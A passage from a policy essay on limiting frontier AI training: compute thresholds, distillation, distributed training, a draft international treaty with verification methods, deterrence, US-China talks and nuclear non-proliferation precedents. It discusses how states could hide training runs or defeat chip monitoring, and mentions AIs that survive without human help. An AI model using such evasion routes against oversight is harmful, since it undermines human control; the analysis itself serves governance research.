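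A law that counts only the operations used to train a copy of a model leaves out the much larger number used to train the original. As the Future of Privacy Forum noted, New York's RAISE Act at first dealt with this by also covering smaller models that developers had derived from large ones. New York has since followed California's law, which has no such clause.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. If an average exchange had 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion active weights on that many tokens would take about 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

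Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders cannot inspect its account records. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation explains all of those models' progress. But whoever does the copying, distillation would add little to the compute counted toward a threshold. A developer that checks its customers and closes suspicious accounts has a better chance of stopping it.

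Distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model much more than it helps anyone go beyond it. If no company has trained a model with a certain dangerous ability, there is no model to copy it from. A threshold would therefore prevent others from distilling the ability if it kept the largest developers from reaching it, but not if it let those developers reach it under supervision.

### Training across many sites

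Spreading a training run over several sites makes it harder to find, but the law still applies because the number of operations is not reduced. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange results after every small adjustment of the weights, which requires very fast connections inside one building. Newer methods let each site make hundreds of adjustments before exchanging results with the others, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

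A training run of 10^26 operations could in principle be split across 290 sites, each running 100 H100s for 100 days. That would be an enormous conspiracy, involving hundreds of buildings and many people who might talk. But if better methods cut the requirement to 10^25 operations, 29 sites would be enough, and at 10^24 only three would be needed. Splitting a run across sites therefore becomes a serious problem mainly when algorithms also improve.

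Large companies already train models across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. These sites are so large that a government can find them easily. Volunteers who pool chips over the internet have used far less compute. One of their largest models, Covenant-72B from 2026, has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a two-hundredth of the threshold. Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its research, used about 5 × 10^26, a thousand times as many.

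Covenant-72B was trained openly, so it is weak evidence about how large a secret run could be. A secret group would have to recruit trustworthy partners and disguise its internet traffic. Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that internet providers could look for the regular pattern of such traffic, but adds that a competent group might disguise it.

### Thinking longer

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, as OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first models built to do this gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could match an older type trained with 10^26 on those tests.

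California's count includes the extra training that teaches a model to reason like this, but not the reasoning it does afterwards. Even heavy use takes little compute compared with the threshold of 10^26 operations. A model with 100 billion active weights needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token. A thousand copies that each wrote ten million tokens would use 2 × 10^21 operations, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

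Barnett notes that running models at a dangerous scale might require a large cluster, which inspectors could already be watching. That is plausible for automating AI research, where thousands of copies may have to work for months. It is less plausible for hacking, because a model compromised AISI's simulated company network in runs that typically cost $168. A limit on training compute does not restrict that kind of use.

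### The leaders move too

One argument for thresholds is that the leading developers also benefit from better methods, and their compute is growing. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Suppose methods improve 3-fold a year. After 2.1 years, a developer using 10^25 operations can match a model that took 10^26 at the start. A leader that began at 10^26 by then has 29 times as much compute and methods ten times as good, so its new model is equivalent to one trained with 290 times as much compute by the old methods. The small developer can now match the leader's original model, but the leader's advantage has grown from 10-fold to 290-fold.

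This advantage is useful where safety depends on whether attackers or defenders are ahead, as with flaws in well-maintained software. A compute limit that rises with the frontier works well in these cases because it keeps the regulator focused on the few models that defenders cannot yet match.

A fixed limit on training compute doesn't help when a particular level of ability is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The limit would have to fall along with the compute that the ability requires. If that compute falls 3-fold a year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to come down to about 10^25 after two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the limit would have to come down to about 3 × 10^22, which a single server with eight H100s could do in 100 days. Nobody knows the rate well enough to write either timetable into law. A regulator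 could instead test small models every year and move the limit below the smallest one that has the ability, but somebody would already have trained that model.

Lowering the compute limit also quickly increases the number of models it covers. Kumar and Manning expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 above 10^23 in May 2025, most of them presumably harmless. Large runs would also no longer stand out. GPT-4, the most capable model in the world in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month in December 2025.

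Lowering the limit as training comes to need less compute can therefore delay systems that are dangerous at a fixed level of capability, perhaps by several years if the compute needed falls as slowly as some estimates suggest, and perhaps by one year if it falls as fast as others do. The limit stops working when the necessary training run is small enough to hide among ordinary uses of computers. In Barnett's extreme case, the run would need only a single consumer graphics card. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably also have to restrict some research into better methods.

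## A proposed treaty to stop dangerous training in every country

A limit on training in one country leaves developers everywhere else free to continue. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would set one limit worldwide. They work at MIRI and think that superintelligence built with today's methods could lead to human extinction. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that developers in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years if China stopped too.

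### The terms of the draft

The draft would forbid training a new model with more than 10^24 operations. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller training runs would need no permission. Models that already exist would stay legal, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

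A limit of 10^24 is a hundredth of the usual American threshold, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods keep producing more capable models from the same compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the three others that name a forbidden amount set it higher, at 10^25 or 10^27.

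The treaty would require any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. On optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would take a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24. Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and register every chip in them. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

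Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty could normally buy neither the chips nor the machines that make them, which gives them a reason to join. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, is a diplomatic problem because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the treaty behind them.

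The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body under the council would handle registration and monitoring. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its larger clusters during that time.

### Why the draft restricts training rather than use

Barnett, a co-author of the draft, points out that training is much easier to restrict than use because it takes so many more chips. A government that can find every large data centre can police training, but to police use it would have to find every room with a couple of servers.

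The 16-chip limit would still affect some users. Running Kimi K3, for example, takes 24 H100s, which would count as a cluster that inspectors must monitor. A criminal group that secretly ran K3 on its own servers would therefore violate the rules, although its 24 chips would be far harder to find than a cluster of 24,000. A group with a smaller model might not violate the rules.

Restricting training is enough only if nobody has yet trained a model that is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to require this. That view is harder to defend now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's model research. A treaty that took effect in 2027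 would probably need controls on inference that the draft only sketches.

### Methods of checking

Neither the United States nor China would stop training just because the other promised to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the research organisation RAND, says inspectors have to check that known data centres do only what their owners declare and that nobody has a hidden one. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this, three using technology and three relying on people. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its conclusions don't show that anyone could enforce a limit of 16 chips.

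**Chip records.** No international register of chips exists, but manufacturers and dealers have sales records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Most of the rest could probably be traced with more work, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Those million chips, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, would be enough for dozens of frontier training runs at once. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that hold the chips in only about 15% of cases, although it looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because the smugglers falsified the records.

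Inspections would need no new technology, because anyone who walks into a large data centre can see what it is. Other treaties already use inspectors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Under the draft treaty, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a demand from the council. But the council can make that demand only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country cannot block a surprise inspection, though no member has ever demanded one.

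**Satellites.** A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place beside such a small building. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and building permits for its public database, *AI data centers*, last updated on 23 November 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that other public listings vary in completeness, so images are useful as an independent check.

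Power companies can see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar amounts, so the load alone doesn't identify a data centre. A government could also avoid power companies by generating its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. Electricity data is more useful at known sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter taking at least two readings a second could reveal training at a data centre that had declared only inference. The method worked against most attempts at concealment, and the rest made training slower or less efficient. It applies to training in which the chips work in step, and inspectors would need a meter at the site.

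**Devices on and around chips.** Some AI chips already have security features that could help prove which program they ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat the current versions. They also propose devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing a site has done. Both exist mostly as designs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand a state cheating in secret, and more time to install them. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were switched off.

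Inspectors could start interviewing researchers, technicians and officials almost at once. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff. How much inspectors learn would depend on how well the people they interview can lie. Scientists have not shown that polygraphs can reliably screen people, but a suspicious answer could still justify a closer look.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding whistleblowers the way a US financial regulator does. The regulator pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but say their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

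### How soon would anyone find a secret project?

Scher and colleagues give a timetable for registering clusters, which can be compared with the time each cluster would take to reach the 10^24 limit.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to do 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
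| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Most clusters would be registered shortly before they could break the limit. But this timetable applies to governments that honestly look for chips on their own territory. It is little help in estimating how soon other countries would find a project that a government was hiding.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how large a site a state could hide, but not how long it could stay hidden. They conclude that a 10,000-chip data centre is mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it. If a state does try, they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. If 10^26 operations take 29,000 H100s 100 days, as estimated earlier, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could do them in about a month, and one with 10,000 in about ten months. Other countries would therefore have to find the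 larger site within weeks. Intelligence agencies may be better at this than the public research suggests, since they can intercept messages and recruit spies.

The more people who could each do something, the more likely it is that at least one will. This makes unconstrained AI systems hard to prevent, but it also helps inspectors find secret sites. Suppose 200 people know what a secret site is for, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it in a given year is about 63%. With only 20 people, it falls to about 10%. A large secret project is therefore much riskier for a government than a small one. Whistleblowers become less useful as better methods reduce the chips and staff a project needs.

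### Restricting research as well

The draft also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips, so that better methods don't undermine the limit on training. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research in this way "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid it.

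Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 ways to enforce such rules, including a few that he says are not strictly verification. Whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees could start soon. Others need more development, such as using an AI to read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Similar tools already look for bugs, but inspectors would need proof that the company had shown the tool all its code and that nobody had tricked it.

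Small experiments are the hardest to police. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. There is no known way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually have to test them on more chips. Inspectors at monitored data centres would allow only approved methods in training runs above 10^22 operations, so a secret laboratory could not openly use its inventions there.

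People with the skills to advance frontier AI are also scarce, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, and most would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If the compute needed for a given ability had been falling 3-fold a year before the ban, and progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenfold fall would take at least 21 years instead of two. If it had been falling 60-fold a year, a tenfold fall would take at least five and a half years instead of seven months. Progress would probably slow less than that, because the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first.

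AI systems that can do the research themselves weaken this part of the plan, because a secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model but hardly any of the scarce experts whom inspectors could interview. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the most difficult problem for research limits, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude the same about the treaty as a whole. Scher and Barnett helped draft the treaty, so their papers are not independent support for it, but here both describe its weaknesses.

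### What governments could not undo

In the paper cited earlier for its warning about small training runs, Barnett describes 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they later wanted to, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Could governments reverse it? | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities by computing for longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing such a model; releasing an AI that can survive without human help |
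| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Owners defeating the monitoring of their chips; political influence of AI companies; states refusing verification; lack of will to enforce the rules |

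The five pathways in the first row all involve information, which people can copy and cannot reliably erase. Training a model creates this problem even if the developer never releases it, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with earlier saved versions. Nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone, so a state that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it would still be under suspicion.

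Barnett uses "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that people could modify to cause a catastrophe and models that could greatly help to build a more dangerous successor. By this definition, one of the five could already have happened without anyone knowing, because there is no agreed test for such models. Barnett therefore recommends cheap measures that would keep a treaty possible, such as tracking chips, keeping chipmaking in few countries, and renting computing power to small customers instead of selling them chips. A government could adopt these even if it thought a worldwide halt was a mistake.

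### Enforcement and the risk of war

If a country broke the rules, other members would normally begin with diplomacy, trade sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft lets them sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A country using force would have to publish its reasons, limit the damage to civilians and stop when the danger had passed. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions.

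A promise of this kind is weak protection against war. Countries outside the treaty would not have made the promise, and a government whose territory had just been bombed might well break it. The council would judge afterwards whether an attack was justified, but the United States or China could veto a ruling against itself. The attackers might also be wrong about what was in the building.

Data centres have already become military targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. They show that a country can disable such buildings from a distance, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if someone attacked one in a country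 with nuclear weapons.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed relying on such threats without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one power tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to missiles. The prospect of sabotage would deter every power from trying. Separately, the plan would keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

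The main advantage of this kind of deterrence over a treaty is that it needs no inspectors or signatures. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals cannot reliably see how close a project is to success, so they might miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotaging an AI project means striking first, based on a guess about what the project will become.

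Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). Deterrence has to be compared with the alternatives, and an AI race with no agreed limits could also end in a preventive attack. A threat can deter without being certain, because a government may not want to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data centre with even a one-in-three chance of being destroyed. The observability objection remains serious, but a treaty would partly answer it. Registers and inspections would give rivals better information, and a numerical limit would define a violation. Scher and colleagues in turn regard the threat of force as essential to their treaty. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to halt their own country's AI would probably be worried enough to stop another's. This is plausible for sanctions but much less certain for an attack on a nuclear power.

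### Surveillance and lost benefits

The draft treaty would have governments monitor data centres, track where certain researchers work and interview them about what they do. Scher warns that people could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check only large clusters, run tests that reveal only whether a model passes, and need several countries' approval before disabling any chips.

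Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence itself is the greater threat to freedom, because it could give between one and ten people unmatched power. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is near and that its makers could control it. A simpler defence is that the draft treaty calls for monitoring data centres and some thousands of specialists, whereas Bostrom's general remedy for widely available weapons calls for monitoring everybody. That difference would shrink if the research limits failed. Once a home computer could train a dangerous model, the treaty could work only if home computers were monitored, which Scher and colleagues themselves call morally undesirable. Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could permanently stop any given AI capability from spreading, and would use the time before it spreads to prepare defences.

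The treaty would also deprive the world of the benefits of better AI. People could still use existing models, and the technical body could exempt projects such as medical AI or self-driving cars from the training limit. But nobody could train a new general-purpose model as large as DeepSeek-V3, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies these losses. If the chance is really one in ten thousand, a long halt looks much harder to justify, and delaying for a few years to improve defences might be better.

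### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The draft cannot work unless both the United States and China join, and Scher and colleagues admit that neither had the political will in 2025. But the two governments did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

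Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

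By early December 2026, the two countries had not announced any limits on training, counts of each other's chips or rights to inspect data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure channels between officials. The talks have produced parts of both. The third stage would introduce limits on training and test the methods for checking them.

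## Nuclear weapons, where most states were stopped and a few were not

The draft AI treaty copies several ideas from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Five years earlier, four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March 1963, John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Today there are nine, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists the other five as China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

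Dozens of other states have the money and scientists to build a bomb, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. They have gone without one for decades, which is better evidence that limits can work than anything in the short history of AI rules.

### Treaty, inspectors, suppliers and allies

The first proposed limit was much stricter than the NPT, and it failed. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The two powers began to cooperate only after China's first test in 1964 surprised them both. By then each had a large arsenal and wanted to keep others from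 getting one.

The NPT is therefore an unequal bargain. Five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep theirs, and in return they promised to work towards disarmament and help others with civilian nuclear technology. All other members promised never to build a weapon. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. The draft AI treaty would stop the leading countries too, so in this respect it is closer to the Baruch Plan.

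Members without weapons must open their nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For two decades its inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments had declared, so they could easily miss a secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found a secret weapons programme in Iraq that might have been less than a year from its first test. The agency then started looking for undeclared sites too, and more than 130 countries have accepted a stricter agreement that helps it do so. The agency still largely missed a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007.

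Countries that sell nuclear equipment also agree on what to withhold. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's 1974 test, which used material from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Security guarantees, which are mostly separate from the treaty, reduced states' desire to build nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had less need for their own because the United States had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Many other states complained that the treaty gave them too little protection of this kind.

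### Who tried, and who stopped

| What happened | States |
|---|---|
| Tested a weapon before the treaty | United States, Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France, China |
| Built weapons and never joined the treaty | Israel, India, Pakistan |
| Joined, left and then tested a weapon | North Korea |
| Built weapons and dismantled them | South Africa |
| Inherited Soviet weapons and gave them up | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
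| Pursued or explored weapons and gave up the effort | Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya |
| Lost their programmes through war or bombing | Iraq, Syria |
| Enriched uranium to near weapons grade, with no known weapon | Iran |

South Africa dismantled six weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, as apartheid and the wars on its borders were ending. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection, stopped their weapons programs under American pressure. Taiwan's second attempt ended in 1988, after the deputy director of its nuclear institute, who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Scher and colleagues hope similar informants would expose a secret AI project.

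According to CSIS, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. But CSIS also says that Libya, Iran, Syria, North Korea and Iraq tried to cheat while they were members. The treaty has no enforcement mechanism of its own, so when inspectors report a violation, other governments decide whether to respond with sanctions, threats or bombing.

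Iran shows how force can get in the way of inspection. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 it and Israel went to war with Iran. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that by late May, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025, so outsiders know less than before about what is there. That same month, the treaty's 191 members ended a four-week review without agreement, for the third time in a row. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Treaty Talks End Without Deal Amid US-Iran Dispute*, one important reason was a clause saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The treaty remains in force, though a failed review does not help its authority.

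### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

The gap between Kennedy's 25 and today's nine is a poor measure of the treaty's effect. Kennedy was answering a question about a nuclear test ban and describing what might happen "unless we are successful". Some of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb very much.

Statistical studies have reached mixed conclusions about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 of them, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Researchers have also studied other causes of proliferation, including long rivalries and military disputes, which can make a state want a bomb, and foreign help with sensitive technology, which makes one easier to build.

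The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure, mainly because governments chose whether to join. Some joined because they had no interest in nuclear weapons, so the treaty changed nothing for them. Others wanted weapons but joined under pressure, then found that inspectors made cheating too risky. Both groups appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons, and governments in the second group have strong reasons to claim they never wanted them.

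Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to avoid this problem in 2016 by comparing members with non-members that were very similar, including in how likely they were to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, and a member 1.14%. If these are the chances of starting a programme, and each year is independent, about 75% of non-members and 21% of members would start one within 20 years. Governments hide their interest in weapons, so the comparison can't be perfect, but the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The treaty probably prevented some states from building weapons, though nobody can say how many.

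In the terms used earlier for AI, the treaty and the alliances around it mostly lowered p, the chance that a capable state would build nuclear weapons. Supplier controls slowed the growth of n, the number of capable states, but did not stop it.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing whether a country could design a nuclear weapon without access to secret information. It gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed a weapon before. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, they could use only unclassified sources and technical help. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so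 that the supervisors' visible reactions could not give them hints.

Livermore's Nth Country Experiment was supposed to last one year and took three. After it ended in 1967, James Frank, a senior weapons designer, told the physicists that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the experiment proves so much. He points out in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012) that censors removed most of the technical evaluation from the public report, and that what survives suggests the physicists were too confident about how powerful the explosion would be. He guesses the design would have produced a few kilotons at most. Records released since then show that Frank described the experiment to officials as a success, and that a State Department notice called the design "workable".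 But nobody built the bomb, and the details are still secret. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have designed it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

Even in Wellerstein's view, making the material would have been far harder than producing the design. The experiment's report estimated that the plants to make it would need several hundred staff and cost about $60 million to build (about $600 million in today's money) and $10 million a year to run. The design took about three years of work by one physicist. The National Security Archive still describes access to material as the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation.

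The $600 million happens to be close to the $800 million estimated earlier for enough H100s to do a frontier training run in 100 days. But someone who stole the Livermore design would still have needed the plants, whereas someone who downloads Kimi K3 doesn't need the chips that trained it.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, helped several countries make the material for nuclear weapons, which was the hardest part for them. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that uses centrifuges to enrich uranium. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 knowing the technology and its suppliers well, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*, and built an enrichment plant there within a few years. The Nuclear Museum says he bought twice as many centrifuge parts as he needed and later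 sold equipment abroad.

Iran became a customer of Khan's network in the late 1980s, and North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya ordered the most. *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a deal for a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges, uranium gas and a weapon design. The plant would have needed about a million parts, many of which the network made in a Malaysian factory and shipped through Dubai. Khan also made an offer to Iraq, but Saddam Hussein turned it down.

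The network operated for about 15 years. Western intelligence services eventually recruited informants inside it, and on 4 October 2003 American and Italian officials took five containers of centrifuge parts off a ship bound for Libya. That month Iran admitted to the IAEA that it had foreign suppliers. Libya publicly gave up its programme in December, and its disclosures forced Pakistan to investigate. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and received a presidential pardon the next day. He spent five years under house arrest in his mansion and withdrew his confession during that time. He also claimed that the Pakistani government had known everything. His customers' long-standing ties with Pakistan's military make it hard to believe that he acted entirely alone.

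His associates also got off lightly. By September 2011, none of them was in prison, according to TIME (2011). Malaysia released his main middleman because his actions were largely legal there. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years, but he was unlikely to serve any more time after his pre-trial detention, according to the Arms Control Association's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*. Three members of a Swiss family, the Tinners, had also worked for the CIA, and the Swiss government destroyed evidence against them under American pressure. The two sons were sentenced to 50 and 41 months but had already spent enough time in detention to avoid further jail time, and their father's sentence was suspended, according to Swissinfo's *Tinner family avoids jail*. In January 2009, five years after the network was closed, the United States imposed sanctions on 13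 people and three companies, according to the State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009).

In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to make this kind of trafficking a crime, though many had not done so by 2011. A ban on unlicensed AI would have the same weakness if one country with good internet connections failed to adopt it.

Politics also protected Khan. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment work, but began negotiating to restore it within months, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. It cut aid again in 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and lifted most of the remaining restrictions after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan again. A supplier in a country that a great power needs can expect some tolerance, and the same could be true of suppliers of chips or model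 weights.

Results varied among Khan's customers. Much of Libya's equipment hardly left its packing crates, because the country lacked people who could make it work. Iran started with drawings and samples and has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge, though researchers still disagree about how much Khan's help mattered. A buyer of stolen model weights needs three servers and someone who can run them, rather than the capable state that nuclear equipment requires.

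### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Many proposals for AI treat chips like nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival powers share an interest in keeping chips from terrorists, as they did with bomb material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for controlling AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips.

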